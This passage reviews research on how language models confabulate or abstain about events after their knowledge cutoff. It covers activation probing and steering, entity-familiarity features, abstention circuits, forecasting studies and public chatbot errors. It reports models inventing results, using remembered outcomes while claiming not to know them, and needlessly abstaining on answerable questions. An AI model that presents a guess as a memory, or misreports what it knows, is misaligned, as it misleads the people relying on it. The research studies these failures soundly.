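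The Qwen margin is less robust than it appears in the table. It falls from 7.7 points to 3.9 when the labels come from the web-searching grader. (The 7.7 differs slightly from the table because this check refitted the text classifier.) Kazei also reports the best of 29 sets of hidden states, which slightly favours the probe even when there is no signal to find. A shuffled-label test on a related probe put that bias at about 0.6 points, too small to explain the result. Many questions came from the same templates, so near-duplicates could appear in both the training and test data, but this should help the text classifier at least as much as the probe.

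A probe for whether the answer would be *correct* did much worse on Qwen. It beat the best classifier without access to the hidden state by 2.4 points on all questions but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. Just before it answers, this model's hidden state seems to carry information about whether it will abstain, but little about whether an answer would be true. Llama again differed, with its correctness probe beating a classifier using the question text by 24.9 points on PopQA, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B.

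### An opening that does not decide the answer

Kazei then tested whether pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state along the probe's direction could turn confabulations into abstentions. Kazei applied the push once, at the end of the prompt, and did not interfere with the rest of the answer. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind, with the size of the push as a multiple of the hidden state's average length. Negative numbers are pushes away from abstention.

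| Push | Wrong answers that now open like an abstention | Wrong answers that become abstentions | Abstentions that become wrong answers | Correct answers that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 77% | 93% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| None | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| +0.3 | 50% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| +0.9 | 97% | 30% | 0% | 57% |
| +1.8 | 100% | 30% | 0% | 53% |

Shifting the hidden state by about its own magnitude made nearly every wrong answer open with a word such as "As", which is how this model usually begins an abstention. Only 30% of those responses went on to abstain, and the rest still gave an answer.

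One question was who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*. The director was Jacques Audiard, but the model originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began its answer with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. The model had no stored answer, and the cautious opening led it to invent a different name.

Steering the hidden state seems to do little beyond choosing the answer's first word. When Kazei forced the answer to begin with "As" without changing the hidden state, 37% of the same wrong answers became abstentions. Forcing "No" changed 27% to abstentions. With 30 questions per test, there are too few to distinguish these rates from the 30% achieved by steering.

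This helps explain answers that begin "As of my knowledge cutoff..." and then report an invented event. The model writes one word at a time, and "As of" can lead as naturally to "2024, the film was directed by" as to "my last update, I have no information". A cutoff notice can therefore be a learned opening phrase, and the model may still produce a name where one would normally appear.

Some wrong answers open like abstentions even without steering. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions, and all 12 started with one of its usual abstention openings. Typically, it wrote "I'm not aware of...", then "However, I can tell you that...", then the false answer. On Qwen, 3 of the 30 wrong answers opened like abstentions before any steering. If that rate held for all 246 wrong answers, about 25 would open this way, compared with 147 abstentions, so such an opening would end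 in a wrong answer about one time in seven. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate, and some of the wrong answers may be denials that begin "There is no...".

Pushing in the other direction turned most abstentions into wrong answers and very few into correct ones. So although GPT-4o may have withheld a stored fact about the 2023 Biden–Xi meeting, Qwen3-1.7B does not seem to have had correct answers to withhold for most of these questions.

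In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30–40% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3–20% for random directions. An initial result of 87% had made the model look much easier to steer, but that push was about six times the size of the hidden state, large enough to cause odd side effects. Llama gave too few wrong answers for a useful test.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

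Other research concerns names instead of dates. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Some features correspond to a recognisable concept. One was active mainly on known names of all four kinds, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another mainly on unknown names, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

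These features affect whether the model abstains. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the model's ability to represent that feature made abstentions much rarer. In one example, about a player unknown to the model, Leo Barnhorst, the unaltered model gave his birthplace as Berlin. With the feature strengthened, it answered that it couldn't find any information about him.

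Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about a player, its later parts attend to the name and retrieve facts associated with it. When the unknown-name feature is strong, those parts give the name less weight, so they retrieve less information about the player.

One of their tests used material from after the cutoff. They ran 283 titles of songs released after August 2024 through three models and recorded how often each feature was active.

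| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

New songs mostly registered as unfamiliar, as expected, but the warning was missing for a quarter to nearly half of them. Song titles often reuse ordinary phrases and older titles, so some new ones may have looked familiar. The test measured only the features and included no questions about the songs, so it can't show how many of the missing warnings would have led to invented answers.

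Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. A group of features is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information. For a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and the model answers. For the made-up name Michael Batkin, the default stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

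This mechanism can also fail on its own. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress abstention, and the model then produces an answer with no fact to base it on.

### Is abstaining or answering the default?

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains as the exception, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence is the counts and a search of 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder for Qwen. Several features marked abstention, including one that was active in every abstention and made the model more likely to write "As". No comparable feature marked confabulation, so inside this model an invented answer looks like any other attempt at an answer. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, such as film awards. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation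 in the hidden states, so it could have missed a marker of confabulation.

Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude as a model that abstains by default, citing Ferrando and colleagues' work on familiar names. But Ferrando and colleagues don't describe abstention as the default, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. Removing the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain less, which suggests that an unfamiliar name has to switch abstention on. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. If familiar names switched abstention off, the reduction should have been large.

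The claims about Claude and Qwen also rest on different evidence. Anthropic traced connections between features for particular questions, while Kazei counted answers and looked for features that distinguish them. Kazei's counts would look the same even if Qwen had an abstention mechanism that was always active but nearly always suppressed by other parts of the model.

How often a model abstains seems to depend on post-training. According to Kazei, Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that identified questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and taught it to decline them, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing equivalent. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers did add examples encouraging refusals, which may be why Gemma's abstention rate falls between the other two. Size matters less, since Qwen3-4B abstained on only 1.6% of PopQA questions.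 When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* changed the reward used to train Qwen3-8B, the model began to abstain on more than half of PopQA.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that push it towards answering or abstaining. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions could be answered. The other half couldn't, either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying text lacked the necessary information.

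They began by measuring which way a model leans before it writes anything. A model gives every possible next word a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined the margin

Δ = (highest score of any other word) − (highest score of an abstention word).

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher Δ about 81% of the time, so the models were responding to the difference. Even so, they leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

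To find the components that affect this decision, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to many of each model's components. They trained the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second training objective pushed every dial open or closed. The dials yielded to that push unless their components affected the decision. Nguyen and colleagues call the components whose dials didn't yield the commit-abstain circuit, which made up a median of 5.2% of each model.

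In all ten models, the components classed as favouring an answer tended to be in earlier layers than those classed as favouring abstention. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the model first builds up a push towards answering, which a later correction is often too weak to reverse. When they made the abstention components up to three times as strong, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening these components 1,000-fold didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas strengthening the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions.

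On this account, removing the answering components should make a model abstain more, but it mostly had the opposite effect, switching 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The classification method may explain this. A component counts as favouring answers if its effect on Δ is more positive for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, even if it lowers Δ on both. Some "answering" components may therefore help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result similarly, since removing these components also made Δ much worse at separating the two kinds.

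The strongest evidence that models lose useful information comes from a small classifier that used each circuit component's contribution separately. It correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the models' own leanings. It also cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models lost some of the information needed for better decisions by adding up the contributions.

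It isn't known whether the same holds for post-cutoff questions. One of the three test sets includes questions about future events, but a question about last month's match looks answerable, so the components that respond to unanswerable questions may not respond to it.

### A familiar event with an unknown result

The 2026 football World Cup is a useful case for comparing the explanations. The tournament's name is among the most familiar to a model with a January 2025 cutoff, but the model's training data can't include the winner. None of these studies tested such questions systematically, so the outcomes below are inferred from each explanation on its own.

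| Question | If unfamiliar names trigger abstention | If recent dates trigger abstention |
|---|---|---|
| "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" | The model names a winner | The model is more likely to abstain |
| "Who won the last World Cup?" | The model names a winner | The model names a winner |
| "Who directed..." a 2026 film with an unfamiliar title, no year given | The model abstains | The model names a director |

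ConfabQA has a few examples like the first row. Qwen3-1.7B gave answers that counted as abstentions when asked about a 2025 Academy Award and the top prize at the 2024 Venice Film Festival. Both events are famous, so a familiar name doesn't always prevent abstention in that model.

Name recognition also can't fully explain when larger models abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 95% of news questions from after its last drop in accuracy, even though news questions are full of well-known people and events. The test invited abstention, which may have raised the rate, but a model that relied only on recognising names would have answered many more. Sonnet 4 may also respond to the date, or to a narrower signal that distinguishes knowing the World Cup from knowing who won a particular one. Nobody has yet run ConfabQA's measurements on a model of that size.

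The second row is the most worrying because neither cue would stop the model from answering. It might name Argentina, the 2022 champion. Base models usually gave this kind of outdated answer when van Adrichem and colleagues asked about the "most recent" event of some type. If the question were about a single match between two famous teams, the model would have to invent the result.

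## Forecasting experiments: whether models separate recall from prediction

If a model treated recall and prediction as different tasks, it should be less confident about events after its knowledge cutoff and should not claim to remember them. It should also be able to set aside an outcome it remembers when someone asks for a forecast. Researchers want to test for that ability because it would let them measure forecasting skill on past events instead of waiting months for new ones to end.

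### Confidence before and after the cutoff

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy. Of the 477 questions (the paper also gives the total as 470), 201 were resolved before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs and 276 after the latest.

The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The later questions were only slightly harder. In the first two weeks after each question opened, Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one.

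Li and colleagues also tracked two models' scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 in January 2025. Every prompt in these runs told the models to ignore everything after 2022, so that instruction can't explain why the scores worsened at different dates.

An average score of 0.24 also means that at most 24% of the answers could have been both certain and wrong, since each such answer scores 1 and a perfect answer scores 0. The flat answers about the tennis match, which were right 60% of the time, averaged 0.40. Models therefore do become less certain about events they never saw when they have to give a probability.

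The format of the questions probably helped. "Will Israel and Lebanon have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025?" is in the future tense, and a request for a probability signals that the task is a forecast. A user who asks "When did the ceasefire start?" gives neither cue.

### Asking whether an answer is known or guessed

Qian and colleagues, who used financial questions to show that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended years before its stated cutoff, also asked models whether they knew an answer or were guessing. One question asked the model to choose a value, such as US inflation in June 2023, from four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

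Qian and colleagues selected and scored the table's 1,340 facts so that a model gains nothing by repeating the previous month's figure or by always answering that interest rates stayed the same. A model guessing at random would get about 27% right. "Before" and "after" refer to the quarter in which each model's measured accuracy dropped, not to its stated cutoff.

| Model | Claimed to know, before | Claimed to know, after | Accuracy on facts it said it didn't know, before | The same, after |
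|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 0% | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 4% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 3% | 37% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 22% | 31% | 27% |

Three of the four models almost completely stopped claiming knowledge when their knowledge ran out, but Llama-3.3-70B still claimed to know 22% of the later facts. Its claims lasted until early 2023, which is closer to its stated cutoff than the point seven quarters earlier when its accuracy fell to chance. Its training text may well have contained those facts, so the claims look more like false confidence about partly learned material than inventions about a period the training text didn't cover.

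Smaller models did much worse. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts in the benchmark, but it chose the right value for only 38% of the ones it claimed to know.

GPT-5 erred mostly on the side of caution. It chose the right value for 75% of the pre-cutoff facts that it said it didn't know. Qian and colleagues treat this as hidden knowledge, which is a serious problem for their purpose because someone who tests a trading strategy only on facts that the model disclaims would still be testing it on outcomes that the model can often identify.

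The disclaimers may be more honest than this suggests. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the month-end share prices but chose the right one 59% of the time. The options differ by about a typical month's price change, so a model that remembers roughly where a share was trading could often pick the right price without remembering the exact figure. "I don't know, but my best guess is 55.51" would then fairly describe what it did. The gap between correct choices and claimed knowledge was much smaller for US Federal Reserve decisions, which involve no exact figure.

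Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether an answer is remembered or inferred. It shows that GPT-5 can distinguish the periods before and after its cutoff when "I do not know" is a listed option, but not that it would give that answer on its own in conversation.

### False memories of past events

Researchers can also test claims of memory by asking about past events and checking the details. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* as part of Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. People on Kalshi trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability.

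For the recall test, Yang and colleagues chose 100 events from before October 2023, earlier than any tested model's cutoff. They asked each model to say whether it recognised the event and, if so, to give the outcome and at least two details that could only come from memory. The prompt also included a warning not to make up specifics.

The results varied widely by model and subject. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning effort, was right about every event in economics and politics that it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but were wrong about almost all of those in weather and politics. The weather questions asked for figures such as the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023, and many of the political ones asked for President Biden's approval rating on a particular day. Few training documents would contain such figures,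 although the questions resemble many that the models had seen.

Recall could be imprecise even when it was correct. When asked which song topped the Billboard Hot 100 on 13 July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" with a probability of 100%. It based this on the chart dated 15 July, which it treated as the chart for 13 July.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, reused the prompt with more questions and newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Their 1,300 yes-or-no questions came from Polymarket, another prediction market, and had closed in 2023 or 2024. The models reported no memory of the outcome for 21–33% of the questions. Their scores imply that when they did claim to remember, they named the wrong outcome at most 6–12% of the time.

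That error rate understates how many of the memories were unfounded, because a model can easily guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The published statistics imply that about 70% of the questions had the same answer. A model with no memory of the events could "recall" that answer every time and be wrong on only about 30% of questions. If unfounded memories were wrong at that rate, they could make up as many as 20–40% of all claimed memories, though the real share is probably lower.

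False memories also seem to be associated with worse forecasts. For each question, Bhaskara and colleagues looked at how well the model had recalled the ten most similar past events. Compared with an event the model recalled correctly but with some wrong details, each misremembered event was associated with a Brier score about 0.020 worse, and each event it had no memory of with a score only about 0.007 worse. They conclude that a model does better when it recognizes that it doesn't know about an event than when it confidently misremembers it.

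The link to real forecasting is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The main analysis of recall and error uses resolved questions, whose outcomes the models may have remembered. For open questions, Bhaskara and colleagues could compare forecasts only with market prices. Models with better recall of similar events came closer to the price as measured by squared difference, but not significantly closer as measured by log loss.

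Neither study used the recall prompt to ask about events after the models' cutoffs. That would be a simple and useful test, because any claim to remember such an event would be false.

### Setting aside a remembered outcome

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model can forecast as if it had forgotten what happened, which they call "simulated ignorance". They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction had worked, the models should have scored about as badly on the outcomes they had seen as on those they hadn't.

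The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap averaged about 0.07, more than six times the 0.011 difference for Metaculus users. (In the comparison with those users, the paper gives the models' gap as 0.13, but this appears to be the figure without the instruction.) The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars so heavily.

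Questions about the last quarter of 2024 allow a more direct comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data should include the outcomes, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events after both models' cutoffs, scoring 0.21 against 0.23, so greater forecasting skill can't explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions.

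This comparison depends on DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff, which is uncertain. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in others, while Qian and colleagues report that DeepSeek has not published one. On Qian and colleagues' financial facts, the model's accuracy dropped in the third quarter of 2024, as did GPT-5's. DeepSeek-V3.2 may therefore have known only some of the late-2024 outcomes, presumably the most widely reported ones.

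Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before they answered. GPT-4o then checked the text for facts from after the date limit, and its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 94% of a sample of 36. It found no such facts in 98.8% of the texts from models the paper classes as trained for reasoning, and in 98.2% of the texts from the others. Yet the reasoning-trained models had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others.

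A check like this can find only what the model writes down. A remembered outcome can also influence which past cases the model treats as relevant, how heavily it weighs each argument and its final estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimating the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, wrote that such ceasefires were rare and that a rough starting point might be 10–20%, then answered 4%. The quoted reasoning uses nothing from after the date limit. Because 4% is also a sensible forecast without hindsight, the evidence of leakage has to come from scores over many questions.

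Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable reasoning that leads to the answer they remember. The comparison is too rough to establish this. The reasoning group has only three models, all of which are large and probably remember more outcomes to begin with. The other group includes the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI also trained to reason.

Qian and colleagues found much the same with a different prompt, which set the date to the end of the month before each fact and told the model to answer as it would have then. GPT-5's rate of claiming to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, with its rate rising from 37% to 46%. In most of these models, the date reduced claims to know the outcome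 but had little effect on the answers themselves. Similarly, in van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, stating a year changed the year that models named more than the verb tense they used.

A better prompt might do more. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests a recall-based prompt with GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. But it scores the final answer, and one of its measures counts any change from the model's usual answer as a success. A model could pass while its probabilities still reflected what it had memorized.

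These results are only indirect evidence about invented reports of later events. A model that fails at simulated ignorance can't keep an outcome it remembers out of its forecast, whereas a model that invents a match result presents a guess as a memory. The two failures needn't go together. GPT-5 used remembered outcomes in its "predictions", but it almost never claimed to know a financial fact from after its cutoff. People also struggle to ignore an outcome they know, which psychologists call hindsight bias, but they can usually still tell a memory from a guess.

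These results suggest that a model that says "I predict" may still have learned the outcome in training, especially if the event fell between its stated cutoff and its release. Both prompts asked the models to play a role, so a model that called a remembered price a prediction was following instructions, not deceiving anyone.

### Forecasts written as stories

Pham and Cunningham (2024) took the opposite approach in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* and asked models to narrate future events as if they had already happened. In the spring of 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, who would win the main Academy Awards of March 2022. One prompt listed the nominees and asked for the most likely winner. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the result. Two research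 assistants ran each prompt 50 times.

| Award and actual winner | GPT-4 named the winner, direct question | GPT-4 named the winner, story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. Asked directly about Best Actor, it made no prediction in almost half of the trials and named several people in another 26%. When it chose one person, it chose Smith 19 times out of 26 (73%). The story prompt raised that share to nearly 100%, so it also changed which name the model chose, but this effect was much smaller than the improvement shown in the table.

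The near-unanimous results are suspicious. Nothing known in September 2021 could justify naming Kotsur in 100 scenes out of 100, and DeBose won for *West Side Story*, which did not reach cinemas until that December. Some later text may have leaked into GPT-4's training data, and the story may have bypassed its training to avoid discussing later events, as a changed cutoff date may have done for GPT-4o and the Biden–Xi meeting. GPT-4 could also have predicted DeBose's win without leaked text, since Rita Moreno had won the same award for the same role in the 1961 film.

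Several failures are evidence against a large leak of post-cutoff information. GPT-4 named *CODA* as Best Picture in only 18% of scenes, although the Best Picture winner should be at least as well known as the best supporting actor. Neither model could name the teams in the last four of the 2022 US college basketball tournament, the winning lottery numbers or the highest-grossing films of early 2022, with or without a story. GPT-3.5's stories also repeated the same wrong answer, giving Kotsur's award to J. K. Simmons in 83% of scenes.

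Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment figures. Both models refused every direct request. When the story had an unnamed economist lecture to students, most of the inflation figures were wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, the range of GPT-4's figures included the real inflation rate in many months, though often only at the edge. For October 2021, a month after the cutoff, the middle 90% of its inflation figures ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. Telling the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the predictions worse.

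Each of these speeches gives one exact figure for each month, so someone who read only one would not see the range across speeches. A hundred stories together can work as a rough forecast, because the share that name Chastain is a kind of probability. A single story has the form of a confabulation, and it would be dishonest if the user had not asked for fiction.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) repeated the comparison with 12 newer models and found that stories usually made forecasts worse. The 464 questions came from Metaculus, 334 in a main set and 130 in a second. Both prompts included summaries of news articles. For the second set, Lu collected the articles on the day each question opened, so they couldn't reveal the outcome. The table gives Brier scores for six of the models.

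| Model | Direct, main set | Story, main set | Direct, second set | Story, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

Stories scored worse for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 on the second, although some of the differences were too small to be meaningful. Qwen3-235B was an exception on both sets, and its scores hardly changed.

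With the story prompt, the model writes a film script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, look back on the event the day after it was due. The prompt includes the claim that the forecasters' models are "NEVER wrong on any topic, even war, sports, and politics", which Lu added because the experts in some scripts otherwise admitted that they had been wrong. The two Claude models were underconfident with this prompt, although the claim might be expected to make every forecast overconfident. Events that were given a probability of about 50% in their stories happened about 80% of the time.

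The direct prompt instructs the model to look for similar past events, list arguments on both sides and check its answer. The fictional prompt requires a script of under 150 words, which leaves little room for these steps. Some of the loss may therefore come from less reasoning rather than the fictional frame.

Differences in setup and scoring help reconcile the studies. GPT-4 in 2023 often refused to predict, so asking for a story helped by getting it to answer. Lu's models were given news and almost always answered direct questions, so asking for a story could add little. Pham and Cunningham also counted how often a model named the winner, which, unlike the Brier score, doesn't penalise false certainty.

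### How accurate labelled forecasts are

According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a 2023 study found that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50%. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark where lower scores are better, the best models of 2024 scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the human crowd's forecast. Members of the public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 projection that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

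In Prophet Arena's main test, on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, the best models were about as accurate as the market. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market price scored 0.187, where lower is better. About three-quarters of the events were sports matches, which seem to be harder to predict. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced a sample so that sports made up a quarter of it, GPT-5's score improved from 0.179 to 0.128.

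Yang and colleagues also measured calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The error was 3 percentage points for o3, 4 for GPT-5 and 7 for the market price. DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 16.5 points and a Brier score of 0.303, which is worse than the score for always answering 50%.

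The prompt gave these models recent news and the current market price, so a model could score nearly as well as the market by repeating the price. Accuracy was worst when the models had neither the news nor the price.

Lu's models had news but no separate feed of market prices, and o3 still scored 0.135. Most of the models were overconfident about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B, for instance, was almost certain of events that happened only about half the time. Lu concludes that human experts remain far ahead, with a score of 0.0225, but this seems to compare the experts' median score with o3's average over questions. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. Those questions may have been harder or easier than the full set, so the figures don't show whether o3 or the experts forecast better.

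The 2026 football World Cup gave researchers 104 matches that no model could have seen in training. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker. The models made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and in how honestly they assessed their own performance.

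Forecasts are much less informative when a model must rely on what it learned before its cutoff. Bhaskara and colleagues asked for such forecasts on open Polymarket questions, and the answers typically differed from the market price by about 27 percentage points. On Li and colleagues' later questions, the average score of 0.24 was barely better than always answering 50%. Part of the reason is that Metaculus favours questions whose answers are in doubt. Metaculus users, who could read the news, did no better in the first two weeks.

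## Reports from chatbots in public use

On 11 February 2024, the Kansas City Chiefs beat the San Francisco 49ers 25–22 in Super Bowl LVIII, the championship game of American football. Before the game began, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gave users answers that named a winner. This is a clear public case of confabulation about a later event, because there was no result yet for the models to have learned from leaked training text or found on the web.

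### A Super Bowl result before kick-off

The technology news site TechCrunch reported the chatbots' answers about the Super Bowl, and other outlets repeated its story. According to Geo.tv's *Google, Microsoft chatbots generate fictional Super Bowl stats, highlighting GenAI's limitations* (2024), Gemini's answer favoured the Chiefs and Copilot's had the 49ers winning 24–21. MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of the Super Bowl before the game* adds that Gemini's answer gave the Chiefs' quarterback, Patrick Mahomes, 286 rushing yards (yards gained by running with the ball). That would have broken the Super Bowl record of 204. It would be an ordinary passing total for a quarterback, so the model may have labelled a typical passing figure as rushing yards.

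Copilot also described the 49ers' quarterback, Brock Purdy, as rallying the underdogs to an upset victory, according to htxt.co.za. Bookmakers had the 49ers as slight favourites, so the story was wrong even about something people knew before the game.

A Reddit user posted a similar answer after asking a chatbot for the betting odds. The answer began "As of today, February 11, 2024, the Super Bowl already happened!" and reported that the 49ers had won 34–28 the day before. htxt.co.za attributes it to Gemini, but NESN (2024) attributes it to ChatGPT, perhaps because the user posted it in a Reddit group named after ChatGPT. If it came from Gemini, then Gemini named different winners in different conversations, as one would expect if it was guessing.

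The correct date in that answer must have come from the software, the user or a search. The model still placed the game a day too early. The experiments on verb tense suggested that a model with a current date but no current facts may write a report instead of a forecast, and this answer is one example.

The retellings don't give TechCrunch's exact questions, how often it repeated them, or whether Gemini or Copilot searched the web. Search could have contributed to the errors, because many web pages carried predicted scores. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Claude and Bard to predict the Super Bowl result* lists three predictions, all with the Chiefs winning: 30–27 from ChatGPT, 28–24 from Bard (Gemini's earlier name) and 31–27 from Claude. None matches a score that Gemini or Copilot reported as fact.

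Those three scores were labelled forecasts, and the chatbots gave them only after the journalist insisted. When AI Business' *Google’s New Gemini Advanced Predicts Super Bowl Winner* put the question in the future tense, Google's paid version of Gemini made a prediction, while ChatGPT and Claude said they don't make predictions. The Deep View's *$7 TRILLION* reports that ChatGPT also declined to speculate in TechCrunch's test. Across these reports, public chatbots declined to answer, gave labelled forecasts and confabulated about the same game. Asking for a prediction made the task explicit, but a model asked about betting odds had to work out whether the game was over.

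### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes more of the answer, in which ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, also rejected the premise. Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question correctly.

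*Wired* called the false answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) disputes this in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When CJR put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the cutoff was not the real problem and that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

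Web search was therefore available to ChatGPT, but it probably didn't run the first time. The retest doesn't prove this, because by 5 January many more articles about the raid existed and OpenAI may have intervened. Marcus got correct answers just a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test and assumed that OpenAI had already patched the problem. Asking the question twenty times in the first hour would have shown whether ChatGPT searched on some attempts and not on others.

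Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. The company advertises answers drawn from the web in real time, and the chatbot's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so the model had either fairly recent information or at least a recent date. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore given it fewer computing resources. The answer also said, without a date, that no invasion had led to Maduro's capture, which was false. CJR calls the answer technically accurate because of the words "as of late 2025", but those words apply only to the claim that he was president.

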